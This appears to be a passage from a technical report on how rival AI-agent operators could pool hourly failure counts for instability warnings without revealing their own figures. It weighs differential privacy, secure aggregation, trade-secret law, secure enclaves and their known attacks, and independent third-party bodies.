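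Estimates of this kind are often for sale. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Following Limited Rehearing of Decision 23-12-015* (2025), a proposed decision about the ride-hailing company Lyft, cites Lyft's evidence on YipitData, a firm that estimates ride-hailing activity from receipts emailed to passengers. Investors and analysts buy its reports. Published market shares would help B in the same way.

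Comparing the total with public events can reveal even more. Suppose the total jumps from 100,000 to 160,000 in an hour when A's status page reports an outage. The total normally changes by only about 3,000 from one hour to the next, so B can attribute nearly all of the extra 60,000 to A. If the total settles at a new level after D releases a model, the change roughly measures the release's effect on D's failures.

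A long series of totals can reveal effects that no single total could. Suppose A restarts some of its systems every Sunday at 3 a.m., causing an extra 2,000 failures. On any one Sunday, the total's normal fluctuation of 5,000 hides them. After a year, the average of the 52 totals for that hour has an uncertainty of only about 700, so the extra failures stand out. The p% rule does not detect this pattern because it tests each total separately.

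### Publishing less than the total

Operators can reduce all these inferences by publishing only what the warning requires. To compute the average correlation between operators, the group in the earlier example revealed the sum of the five standard deviations, 9.8 thousand, and the sum of their squares, 25.3 million. B can subtract its own 2.4 thousand and its square from these sums and work out that the largest of the other four standard deviations is between about 2.9 and 3.9 thousand. Fluctuations in the example are roughly proportional to size, so B can apply its own ratio of fluctuation to count and estimate that A's count is between about 31 and 41 thousand. From the total alone, B could tell only that A's count was no more than 75 thousand. It would be much safer for the servers to keep both sums hidden and reveal only the average correlation, or whether it had crossed a threshold.

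Some other outputs also reveal more than they appear to. The highest failure count in the group may be a useful warning, but it is also one operator's actual figure. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) proves that when participants compute a maximum among themselves, an eavesdropper who sees the whole exchange can always learn who holds it.

**Ratios** hide the scale. The group could publish each hour's total divided by the average of the previous month, so that a normal hour is about 1.0. B then has no total from which to subtract its 25 thousand. However, one outside figure can reveal the scale of the entire series. If the ratio goes from 1.0 to 1.6 during A's outage, and A reports 60 thousand extra failures, B can infer that a normal total is 100 thousand. The group could instead publish failures as a share of all tasks, but that share would stay the same if a surge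 in demand doubled both failures and tasks, even though the strain on shared services might be greater than ever.

**Coarse bands** hide the exact total. Suppose the group announces only whether it is below 90 thousand, between 90 and 110, or above 110. In a normal hour, B could then infer only that A had at most 85 thousand. However, a slow rise from 100 to 109 thousand would go unnoticed, and nobody could compute an accurate variance from the bands. The bands can still reveal a rise in the correlation between operators. If it rose to 0.5, as in the earlier example, the total would be outside the middle band about 20% of the time instead of 5%, or about five hours a day rather than one, so the change might take a day or more to notice.

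A bare alarm reveals least. One that goes off in 1% of hours reveals an average of about 0.08 bits an hour about all five operators combined. But an operator willing to report false figures can extract more. *McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) presents a tool that automatically finds the inputs that make a secure computation leak most. Given a simple comparison of two hidden numbers, the tool produced a binary search, in which each run rules out about half the remaining possibilities, so finding a 32-bit number takes about 32 runs.

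Operator B could estimate its rivals' combined count by varying the count it reports to an alarm that sounds when the total exceeds 120 thousand. If B reports 40 thousand and the alarm stays silent, its rivals have at most 80 thousand between them. If B reports 50 thousand in the next hour and the alarm sounds, they have more than 70 thousand. The estimate is imprecise because the rivals' counts change between hours, and B could have calculated their combined count directly from a published total. The group can make the attack harder by refusing to rerun the calculation for the same hour, limiting how much a contribution can change between hours, and auditing reports after false alarms.

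A bare alarm's main drawback is that it gives operators little to act on. They would not know how far the total had exceeded the threshold, and they could not check past alarms against what happened next. This is a serious loss because the evidence for early-warning statistics is so mixed. Publishing the totals after a delay would help researchers test the alarm, but it would again expose old figures to subtraction. Calibrated noise is a separate remedy that can be combined with any of these outputs.

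For routine use, a hidden alarm on the variance or the average correlation seems best, with bands available if the alarm is triggered. Competition authorities have their own criteria for aggregated data.

### When telemetry is a trade secret

US and EU law define trade secrets in similar terms. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners sue in federal court, uses the definition in the U.S. Code (2021). That definition covers business and technical information in any form if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), the information must not be generally known among people who normally deal with that kind of information, must be commercially valuable because it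 is secret, and must have been subject to reasonable steps to protect it. The directive sets a minimum level of protection, so national laws may go further, according to *EU Trade Secrets Directive*, a guide by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

Neither definition excludes operational figures. The most useful comparisons come from ride-hailing companies, which have fought in several US states to keep counts of their traffic confidential. In *Lyft, Inc. v. Pa. Pub. Util. Comm'n* (2016), the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania agreed with a regulator that Lyft's total number of trips in one county, over three periods, was not a trade secret. The totals contained no detail about drivers, customers or locations that a competitor could use to target customers. However, the court was applying the regulator's own rule, and noted that the rule defined trade secrets differently from the state's trade-secret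 statute.

In *Lyft, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2018), the Washington Supreme Court upheld a finding that the quarterly reports of rides by zip code that Lyft and an Uber subsidiary had given the city were trade secrets. The court called it a close question, but relied partly on the fact that the reports could show a rival where to launch new products. The trial court had earlier refused to protect the companies' total ride counts, which were less detailed.

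By analogy, A would struggle to claim its monthly failure total as a trade secret. It would have a stronger claim to an hourly series broken down by error type, because a rival could use that to track A's growth, capacity and weak points. A would still need evidence of that value, and any figures already on its status page would not qualify. Age alone would not end the protection. The California Public Utilities Commission's proposed decision accepts that Lyft's trip data still had economic value after five to ten years, though it orders publication because the public interest outweighs the claim.

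Contributing to a well-designed pool appears consistent with reasonable secrecy measures under both laws, which do not demand absolute secrecy. In the Seattle case, the companies could show that they restricted their own staff's access to the reports and did not share them with each other. Operators that emailed one another their hourly counts would have weaker evidence of this kind, although a confidentiality agreement would help. With secure aggregation, A can still say that no rival has received its count. Its case would be stronger if the contract required independent servers, prohibited them from combining their data and allowed publication only of results that pass a disclosure test. But none of the ride-hailing cases involved a cryptographic pool, so this is an inference from general principles.

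Who runs the servers also matters, because a public agency that held the raw counts might have to release them. If it ran just one of the servers, it would hold only random-looking shares. Seattle had told the companies only that it would work towards as much confidentiality as state law allowed. The Washington Supreme Court found that this was not a promise of confidentiality, and that even a promise could not have overridden the city's duty to disclose public records. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether disclosure would clearly be against the public interest and cause substantial and irreparable damage.

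Trade-secret law offers much less protection against inference from a published total. According to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the EU directive permits independent discovery and any other practice consistent with honest commercial conduct. US law also permits reverse engineering and independent derivation. If B works out A's count by subtracting its own figure from a total that A agreed to publish, A probably has no trade-secret claim against B. The operators could forbid this by contract, but a breach would be hard to detect because B can do the arithmetic in private.

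## Differential privacy: noise for users and noise for firms

The operators can also add random noise to a total before they publish it. Differential privacy is the standard method for deciding how much noise to add and stating what protection it gives. The five operators need far more noise to hide an operator than to hide a user. In a total of 100,000 failures, noise that hides any single user is too small to notice, but noise that hides any single operator is nearly as large as the total.

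### How the guarantee works

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), introduced the definition under the name ε-indistinguishability. In its modern form, a randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit's data. If the unit is a user, adding or removing that user's records can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72. An observer whose other information leaves the two cases equally likely can then become at most 73% sure whether the user's records are in the data. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 52%, and at ε = 5 it is over 99%.

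The US standards agency NIST issued its final guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. In the draft, Near and Darais (2023) describe ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments use values up to 20, although experiments have shown that values near 20 do not always protect people. According to NIST, the revisions made the draft's language more precise.

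The amount of noise depends on *sensitivity*, the most that one unit's data can change the result. For a number with sensitivity Δ, Dwork and colleagues draw noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its density at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|/Δ), and its standard deviation is √2 × Δ ÷ ε. If one user's data moves the true result by Δ, the curve also moves by Δ, and its height at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

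The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the dataset. A count of 100 million gets the same noise as a count of 100, which is why the method suits large populations.

The number ε also works as a budget, because privacy losses add up. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 use at most ε = 1 in total. Further calculation on a noisy result uses no more of the budget and cannot undo the protection. For example, once the operators have published noisy totals, anyone can compute the variance or autocorrelation from them without further privacy loss.

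### Hiding a user and hiding an operator

The guarantee has no definite meaning until the group chooses its unit of protection. NIST's glossary entry *unit of privacy* describes this as choosing which datasets count as neighbours. Near and Darais consider this choice in many ways more important to real-world privacy than ε.

For users, the sensitivity has no limit until the operators impose one, because one user could in principle cause any number of failures. Suppose the operators count at most 20 failures per user per hour, and that the figures in the running example already reflect this cap. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 20, or about 28 failures. In 95% of hours, the published total is within 60 of the true one. The total normally fluctuates by 5,000, so the noise makes no practical difference.

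The operators can add this noise inside the secure sum, or each can add noise to its own count. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu et al., 2022) favours a design in which each organisation protects the records it holds and sets its own ε. If each of the five operators adds noise with a standard deviation of 28 to its own count, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only 63. Each operator's users stay protected even if its four rivals subtract their own noise, and operators in different jurisdictions can choose different settings.

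Now suppose the guarantee has to hide a whole operator. The cap must leave room above A's usual 40 thousand, say 50 thousand. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 71 thousand. The published failure total would fall between −50 thousand and 250 thousand in 95% of hours, and it would be negative in about one hour in fifteen.

A lower cap would not help, because it would truncate the counts. With a cap of 10 thousand, A, B, C and D would each report 10 thousand in almost every hour. The total would stay near 48 thousand whatever happened to those four, and the noise would still be 14 thousand.

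User-level noise gives an operator almost no protection. Noise calibrated to 20 failures gives A an ε of 2,000 when measured against A's whole count of 40,000.

### Why noise cannot hide one firm among five

No other noise distribution would solve the problem. Without A, the total would be 60 thousand instead of 100 thousand. If the guarantee hides A at ε = 1, a reader who starts out considering both totals equally likely cannot tell which is correct with more than 73% confidence. Any published figure accurate enough to distinguish them reliably would therefore break the guarantee.

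Dwork and colleagues make the more general point that a dataset of n units needs an ε of at least roughly 1/n to yield a useful statistic. This is no obstacle with 100,000 users, but it rules out small values of ε with five firms. Removing one firm's data changes the probability of a given output by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all five firms' data changes it by a factor of at most e^(5ε). At ε = 0.1 that factor is 1.65, so readers could barely distinguish a normal hour from one in which no firm had any failures.

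Small groups also lose a common way to stretch the privacy budget. When each release uses a random subset of a large population, uncertainty about who was included strengthens the guarantee. Liu and colleagues note that this may not apply to organisations, which typically all take part every time. They also argue that organisations are often the wrong thing to hide, because the people in the records need the protection and the law may require participants to disclose that they are taking part. This argument only partly applies to rival operators, because their counts are commercially sensitive even when their membership of the pool is public.

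*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) likewise says that protecting an institution usually requires a harder trade-off than protecting a patient. Several methods can ease this trade-off.

Adding operators increases the total while the noise stays at 71 thousand. But the fluctuations that a warning statistic measures grow more slowly than the total. If independent operators join in the same mix of sizes, the total's standard deviation grows with the square root of their number. The group would need about 1,000 operators for the normal fluctuation just to equal the noise.

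Dividing the total by its monthly average does not help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise in the same proportion. A normal hour would be 1.0, with noise of 0.71. It works better if each operator divides its count by its own usual level, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and submits that to a joint average. One operator can then move the average by at most 0.08, so the noise is 0.11. The average normally fluctuates by about 0.04, so the noise is about two and a half times the signal, which is better than fourteen times but still poor. The limits also hide any surge above 20%, and E's ratio counts as much as A's even though A has five times as many failures.

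To reduce the noise to 5 thousand, the operators would have to raise ε to about 14, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of more than a million. Near and Darais also describe weaker variants of the definition, but they say none offers a significant improvement when a group releases only a few statistics.

At ε = 1, the same 5 thousand of noise supports a narrower guarantee, which hides a change of 3.5 thousand in any operator's count. A reader could not reliably tell whether A had 40 thousand or 43.5 thousand failures, but could easily tell a normal hour from a complete outage. This guarantee may be worth having if the operators describe it accurately. *DPolicy* (2025) warns that narrow privacy units allow attractive values of ε but create a false sense of privacy.

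Another approach is to protect one chosen secret. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) calculates a privacy guarantee for each organisation's whole dataset, and separately limits what an observer learns about one property of it. For operators, that property might be the share of tasks that fail. Differential privacy holds for any data, but this limit holds only under a stated model of the data, so a rival with better information than the model assumes could learn more.

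If the operators publish only a yes-or-no alarm instead of a total, they can add noise by sometimes deliberately giving the wrong answer. To hide any one operator's data at ε = 1, they would have to reverse the answer 27% of the time. With one reading an hour, a perfectly stable system would produce six or seven false alarms a day. Smarter rules can reduce the errors when no single operator could change the answer, but a single operator often could when there are only five firms and one accounts for 40% of the total.

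None of these options hides a firm well and still produces a useful hourly statistic. Differential privacy can protect the operators' users, but the operators themselves have to rely on secure aggregation, limited outputs and contracts.

### What noise does to the warning statistics

Let Xₜ be the true total in hour t, and let the published figure be Yₜ = Xₜ + Zₜ, with fresh noise Zₜ each hour. Write σ² for the variance of the true total and ν² for the variance of the noise. The noise is unrelated to the data and to the noise in other hours, so it adds nothing to the covariance between one hour and the next. It does add ν² to the variance. Lag-1 autocorrelation is the covariance divided by the variance, so

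measured autocorrelation = true autocorrelation × σ² ÷ (σ² + ν²).

The signal variance σ² is 25 million in both cases. User-level noise has a variance ν² of 800, which lowers the measured autocorrelation from 0.8 to 0.79997. Operator-level noise has a variance of 5 billion, which lowers it to 0.004.

Suppose recovery weakens until the true autocorrelation is 0.9 and the total's standard deviation is 6.9 thousand, as in the earlier example. User-level noise leaves the warning intact. With operator-level noise, the measured autocorrelation rises only from 0.004 to 0.008. Distinguishing so small a change from random variation with reasonable confidence would take about 200,000 hourly totals, or more than twenty years of data.

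The group chose the noise, so it can publish ν², and anyone can then correct for it. An analyst who subtracts 5,000 from the measured variance gets an estimate that is right on average but very imprecise. Subtraction removes only the expected effect of the noise, because nobody knows which values the noise took. With a month of 720 totals, the variance of the noise in the sample will typically differ from 5,000 by about 400, while the analyst is looking for an increase from 25 to 47.

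Correcting the autocorrelation has the same weakness. The analyst has to multiply the measured value by 201, which also multiplies its sampling error. With 720 totals that error is about 0.04, so the corrected estimate would be 0.8 plus or minus about 7.5, even though an autocorrelation can only lie between −1 and 1.

The noise level must also stay constant. If the group changed ε halfway through a month, the measured variance and autocorrelation would both jump even if the agents' behaviour had not changed. Anyone comparing the figures would have to correct each period separately.

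### A month of hourly totals

So far each guarantee has covered a single hour. A 30-day month has 720 hourly totals, and they must all share a privacy budget of ε = 1 to hide a user for the whole month at that level.

How much this matters depends on whether the cap applies to each hour or to the whole month. If each user can add 20 failures every hour, simple composition gives each total an ε of 1/720, and the noise rises to about 20 thousand, four times the normal fluctuation. If each user can add only 20 failures in the entire month, the noise stays at 28, because the user's total effect on all 720 figures is still at most 20. Dwork and colleagues show that the noise in a histogram likewise does not depend on the number of bars.

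Gaussian noise makes the hourly cap less costly. It requires a slightly weaker guarantee, with a small allowance δ beyond the usual limit on probabilities. Sedimo and colleagues set the noise through an intermediate budget ρ, where

noise variance = Δ₂² ÷ 2ρ and ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Here Δ₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes that one user can cause. For 720 changes of 20, Δ₂ is about 537, far below the plain sum of 14,400. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ρ is about 0.021 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2,600. The weaker variants, which did not help with a single total, are therefore well worth considering for a long series.

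| Who is hidden, and for how long | Cap on counted failures | Noise in each total (standard deviation) | Measured autocorrelation if the true value is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user for an hour | 20 an hour | 28 | 0.80 |
| One user for a day | 20 an hour | 680 | 0.79 |
| One user for a month | 20 an hour | 20,400 | 0.05 |
| One user for a month, with Gaussian noise | 20 an hour | 2,600 | 0.63 |
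| One user for a month | 20 a month | 28 | 0.80 |
| One operator for an hour | 50,000 an hour | 70,700 | 0.004 |

To hide an operator for a month, simple composition would require noise of about 51 million in every hourly total. But with the noise in the Gaussian row, the totals are still usable. If the true autocorrelation rose to 0.9, as before, the measured value would rise from 0.63 to 0.79, and an alarm calibrated to measured values could detect the change.

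The monthly cap of 20 failures per user has problems, although it looks like the best choice in the table. A total of 100 thousand failures an hour is 72 million a month, so with fewer than 3.6 million users the cap would discard real failures. Near and Darais mention two ways to enforce a cap, keeping each user's first events or keeping a random selection. Keeping the first events would make the totals shrink during the month as more users reached their limit. Selecting at random from a month's events is impossible for an hourly warning, because most of the month has not happened yet. A monthly cap of 1,000 would be a reasonable compromise for many groups. It requires noise of about 1.4 thousand and gives a measured autocorrelation of 0.74.

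Whatever the period, the budget eventually runs out, so organisations that publish indefinitely start a new one at regular intervals. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* cites Google's Community Mobility Reports, which protected what a user did in one day, and a LinkedIn service that protected each month's activity. Such schemes don't cap a user's total privacy loss. With a new budget of ε = 1 each month, a customer who stays for a year could reach a total of 12. Near and Darais point out that a monthly limit protects what someone does in one month but not what they do every month. A customer whose agents run the same large job each week would be the most exposed.

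### Running totals, trees and matrices

Some questions concern a running total, such as how many tasks have failed since a model update. If the operators add up noisy hourly figures, the noise accumulates. With a monthly cap of 20 failures per user, it reaches about 760 after 720 hours. If they instead add separate noise to every running total, a single failure affects all the later totals, so the totals need more noise, which can reach 20 thousand.

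The classic remedy is the *binary tree mechanism*. For an eight-hour series, the group publishes noisy counts for each hour, for each pair of hours (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), for each block of four, and for all eight. The running total after hour 7 is the sum of the counts for hours 1–4, hours 5–6 and hour 7, so it contains three pieces of noise instead of seven. But each failure appears in four published counts, so each count needs four times as much noise. Doubling the length of the series adds only one more level to the tree, so the error grows slowly.

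*Matrix mechanisms* generalise the binary tree. The group writes the running totals as a table of weights applied to the hourly counts, then factors the table into two. One factor determines which combinations of hours to measure with noise, and the other is used to rebuild the running totals from those measurements. The blocks of a tree are one possible set of combinations. Arkhipov and Kalinin (2026), in *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization*, used numerical search to find a better set for short series, then showed how to extend it to any length. Their method's squared error is about 25 times smaller than the binary tree's, so its standard deviation is about five times smaller.

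The figures below come from applying the leading terms of their formulas to the monthly cap of 20. They are approximate because the formulas are exact only for very long series.

| Method | Noise after 720 hourly counts | Noise after 43,200 counts, one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up noisy counts | 760 | 5,900 |
| Binary tree | 830 | 1,700 |
| Arkhipov and Kalinin | 160 | 340 |

For a month of hourly data, the binary tree is no better than simple addition. Its advantage appears when the operators count every minute.

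Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, proved that for a series of length n, the largest error in any running total must grow at least as fast as log²n ÷ ε. The tree already achieves this rate, so new methods can improve only the constant factor. The limit applies even if the whole series is known in advance, so the difficulty comes from publishing so many overlapping totals, not from publishing them live.

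These methods matter less for the three warning statistics than their prominence in the research suggests. Variance and autocorrelation depend on individual hourly totals, for which independent noise already works well under a monthly cap. Tree noise would complicate the analysis. Successive figures would share some of the same noise, so the autocorrelation formula above would no longer hold, and an analyst would have to correct for the noise's autocorrelation as well as its variance. Matrix mechanisms could still be useful if the group wanted hourly, daily and weekly totals from one privacy budget. Sedimo and colleagues have shown that a matrix mechanism can run inside a secure sum.

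### When one customer runs thousands of agents

All these calculations assume the operators know who counts as one user. Suppose a customer runs 3,000 agents and the operators treat each as a separate user with its own cap of 20. The customer could then add 60,000 failures in an hour. An ε of 1 for each agent becomes an ε of up to 3,000 for the customer, so the noise would not hide whether the customer was active.

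Near and Darais illustrate the mistake with a customer who buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a café sells in a month. If each purchase is protected separately, someone can still work out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Near and Darais recommend protecting all of a user's data together by default.

By that reasoning, the unit for agents should be the customer account, including any agents that its agents start. But a low cap would then remove much of the signal. If one customer causes 6,000 of E's 8,000 failures, a cap of 20 per customer reduces E's count to about 2,000. The cap would hide a runaway loop in one customer's agents, which the operators might want to detect.

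Raising the cap on failures per customer per hour increases the noise again. With a cap of 1,000, the noise for one hourly total is about 1,400 and the measured autocorrelation is 0.74. With a cap of 5,000, the noise is about 7,100 and the autocorrelation falls to 0.27. Hiding a very large customer is much like hiding an operator, because in both cases the noise must grow with the largest contribution it has to hide.

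The group can recover part of the lost signal by also publishing how many customers have reached the cap. This count needs its own share of the privacy budget, but each customer changes it by at most one, so at ε = 1 it needs noise of only about 1.4. A sudden increase from 40 to 90 would be clear. A single customer going from 1,000 failures to 50,000 would still be invisible, and that customer's operator would have to detect it.

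Customers also use more than one operator. *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore defines a guarantee that covers one person's records across all organisations. If all five operators separately apply a cap of 20, one customer can change the total by 100, and noise of 28 gives that customer an ε of 5. A customer who signed up only once can also appear in more than one organisation's records, because the company running an agent and the platform it acts on may both record the same failed task.

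Enforcing one cap across all five operators would require them to match their customer lists, which would disclose far more than the total does. The operators could more simply assume that every customer might use all five and raise the noise to 141, still less than 3% of the total's normal fluctuation. With a cap of 1,000, the same precaution would raise the noise to 7,100, so the operators would have to choose between fully protecting their largest customers and keeping the statistic useful.

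A software company may send all its users' requests through one account, and the operator may be unable to tell those users apart. Protecting the account also protects each user, because no one user's failures can exceed the account's total. A customer that opens fifty accounts is harder to protect, because each account has its own cap. The guarantee covers that customer as a whole only if the operator can link the accounts, for instance through billing records.

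## Who runs the computation: federated analytics, secure hardware and trusted third parties

Applying one cap to a customer who uses several operators requires matching the operators' customer lists. Two servers could do this on secret shares, but only with a great many comparisons of hidden numbers. A single machine or organisation that can read everyone's records could do it easily, provided the operators are willing to trust it. The operators have four realistic arrangements to choose from, and in one of them the records stay with the operators.

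| Arrangement | Where the raw records go | What must go wrong for them to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator computes locally and sends a summary | Nowhere | Someone breaks into the operator itself |
| A secure enclave runs published code on encrypted inputs | Into the protected memory of one processor | The hardware protection fails, or the approved program leaks |
| An independent body collects them under contract | Onto that body's computers | One break-in, one dishonest employee or one court order |
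| A regulator collects them by legal duty | Onto government computers | A break-in, a transfer to another agency or a successful public-records request |

### Federated analytics, from phones to public logs

Federated analytics means computing statistics where the data lie and sending out only summaries. *Federated Analytics* (Ramage and Mazzocchi, 2020) introduced Google's use of the practice with the example of a Pixel phone feature that recognises songs playing nearby. Each phone keeps its own song history. When a phone is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, a server may invite it into a round with several hundred others. The phone counts how often it recognised each song and encrypts the result with secure aggregation, so the server can decrypt only the combined tally. Google's engineers used the tallies to improve the song database, which raised recognition by 5% across all Pixel phones.

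Keeping raw data on its owner's systems protects a phone user much more than it protects a company. Among rivals, the summary statistics are often what a company needs to keep secret, as with A's hourly count, so local computation must be combined with secure aggregation. Local computation also leaves each operator to apply its own definition of a failed task, and nobody else can check the result.

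Even with phones, users had to trust the server. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) points out that a dishonest provider could log individual messages before adding them up. When Google looked for new words typed on its Gboard keyboard, it tried to guard against this by having each phone add noise before uploading. But against a server that looked at individual uploads, the guarantee was only ε = 10 per phone per day, which allows the probability of a given upload to vary by a factor of up to about 22,000 depending on what the person typed. The method also took weeks and often failed in languages with few users.

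*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a replacement built on secure enclaves. An enclave is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. It can prove which program it is running.

1. Google publishes the processing programs and the rules for using them, and records their signatures in a public log that resists tampering.
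2. A phone checks that the rules and the key-management program, called the ledger, appear in the log. It also checks proof that the ledger is running in an enclave.
3. The phone encrypts its data with a key from the ledger and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits.
4. Another enclave asks to process the data and proves to the ledger which program it is running. The ledger releases the decryption key only if the phone's list includes that program.
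5. The program limits how many words each phone can contribute, adds up the counts, adds noise and drops rare words. Only then does an unencrypted result leave the enclave.

The ledger also blocks the same program from analysing the data repeatedly, because an analyst could average away the noise over many runs. If the ledger crashed, the keys and all the data would be lost, so Google runs several synchronised copies. The new system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Its differential privacy guarantee is ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per phone per week.

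Google has since applied the system to records of AI use. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), a language model inside the enclave sorts transcripts from a voice-recording app into topics, and the program publishes noisy counts of each topic with ε = 1 for each user. Anthropic's Clio is similar but publishes free text, without a formal privacy guarantee. Google's version publishes only counts, but its guarantee holds whatever an analyst asks the model.

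The five operators could use this design with little change, each taking the place of a phone. They would write one program together and upload encrypted records that include customer identifiers. Inside the enclave, the program would match the customers, apply a single cap across all five companies, compute the variance or the correlations at ordinary speed and release only the agreed result. This requires no Beaver triples or multiple rounds of messages.

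### How an enclave proves what it is running

The proof is called *remote attestation*. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It then signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key derived from a secret in the chip. The chip's manufacturer certifies that key. Operator A can compile the published source code, compute its fingerprint and check that it matches the one in the report. Changing a single line of the program would change the fingerprint. The report can also include an encryption key that the enclave has just generated, which A can use to encrypt its records so that only this program can read them.

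Attestation confirms which program is running, but not that the program keeps the data private. A program that printed all five counts would pass, so each operator still has to read the code and approve every new version.

Attestation also does not show who controls the machine, and research in 2025 and 2026 has shown that this is a serious gap. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes work by two groups who showed in 2025 that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract secrets from the enclaves of current processors. On some chips these secrets include the attestation key, which lets the attacker forge reports. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) shows that one brief visit to a machine is enough to undermine current Intel and AMD products, and demonstrates a forged report on one of Intel's. It lists data-center insiders, supply-chain tampering and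 government-compelled access as ways an attacker could reach the hardware. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that forges reports on AMD's system using software alone.

The manufacturers are unlikely to fix the vulnerability to physical attacks soon. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because the product is not meant to resist physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. A fix would require changing the processor's memory encryption, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

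The network connection is another weak point. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could silently redirect a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), they tested seven ways of tying the attestation proof to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.

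In practice, then, an enclave is about as trustworthy as the people with physical access to it. This is a problem for AI companies because some of the largest cloud providers also build AI agents and may belong to the pool. If A hosted the enclave, A's technicians would be best placed to attack it. Sakurai proposes that the organisation hosting a machine sign a certificate for its chip's unique identifier, so that users can check whose machine it is. The check takes about five milliseconds and would stop an outsider from passing off its own machine as the host's, but it would not protect against the host.

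Google responded by no longer relying on hardware alone. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server adds the messages up without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the pieces of the key, which can unlock only the noisy total. Individual figures never appear unencrypted in the server's memory, even inside the enclave. The enclave is now used only to prove that the server is running the published code.

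Five companies could get much the same effect by running servers X and Y in separate enclaves, with different hosts and, preferably, chips from different manufacturers. An attacker would have to defeat both enclaves to read A's count. Each operator would also have evidence that neither server was running altered software, which secret sharing cannot provide by itself. This seems clearly better than a single enclave for computing a plain total. A single enclave is much more practical for matching customers, but the operators should then assume that a determined host could read the lists. They could reduce the damage by uploading only the identifiers of customers near the cap.

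### An independent body under contract

The oldest arrangement is to give the records to an outside organisation that promises to release only agreed results. Sectors such as cybersecurity and aviation have such organisations. The arrangement depends on that promise, so the contract needs safeguards that make the promise hard to break and easy to check.

Nobody who sees the records should work for an operator, be on loan from one or share in its profits. A waiting period before analysts can take a job with an operator would also help, because operators might hire them for what they know about rivals.

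The system should log who opened which records and why, and an outside auditor should keep a copy of the log that the staff cannot edit. The log does not prevent misuse, but it makes anyone who misuses the records more likely to be caught.

The warning statistics in this report use windows of a day to a month, so the body could delete raw records after about 60 days and keep only the published results.

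The contract would list the permitted statistics, and the software would compute no others without the operators' approval. Every result would also have to pass a disclosure test such as the p% rule. A body that can see the operators' contributions can run such a test more easily.

Even a body that follows all these rules can fail in ways that two servers holding secret shares would largely avoid. The most obvious is a break-in, which would expose up to 60 days of records from all five companies. That makes the pool a better target than any single member. With secret shares, an intruder would have to break into both servers, and would find little if the servers deleted their shares every hour.

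A court can also override the contract. In May 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A customer suing A could demand A's records from the third party, which might have less reason than A to resist. The contract can require the third party to warn A in time to object, but it cannot authorise the third party to disobey a court order. With secret sharing, no outsider holds a readable copy of A's records, though the court can still order A to produce them.

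Data collected for one purpose tend to be used for others. Records that operators handed over to detect instability could also be used to rank the operators by reliability, settle billing disputes or find customers who break some rule. Each new use may look reasonable, and the data are already available. Under secret sharing, a new use requires new software on both servers, and if the old shares are gone, it can cover only future data. The operators can therefore decide whether to allow a new use before the data for it exist in usable form.

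Finally, the largest member may capture the body. If members pay fees in proportion to their failed tasks, A pays 40% of the budget and A and B together pay 65%. Without leaking anything, A could press for statistics that suit it, delay an alarm that would embarrass it or have a friendly director appointed. Equal votes, a majority of independent directors and a limit on any member's share of the budget would reduce the risk. Cryptography helps less here than with the other failures, since A could also dominate the committee that chooses what the servers compute, but it would still stop A from using the body to get its rivals' raw records.

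### What a person who can see the data can do

The argument for a third party is that real data has problems that are hard to trace without seeing each company's figures. Suppose that after a software update B starts counting each retry as a separate failure, and its hourly count rises from 25,000 to 45,000. The total rises to 120,000, four standard deviations above normal. With secret sharing, the group sees only the total and can't tell which company caused the rise. A range check would not help, because 45,000 is a plausible figure for a company of B's size. An analyst with access to all five companies' series would see that only B's had changed, and could call B to ask why.

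If the increase is genuine, the analyst can investigate whether the extra failures all come from calls to one outside service, or from one customer whose agents run on three operators at once. This means looking at records, forming a guess and looking again. Two servers could run each query on hidden data, but somebody would have to write and approve a new program at every step.

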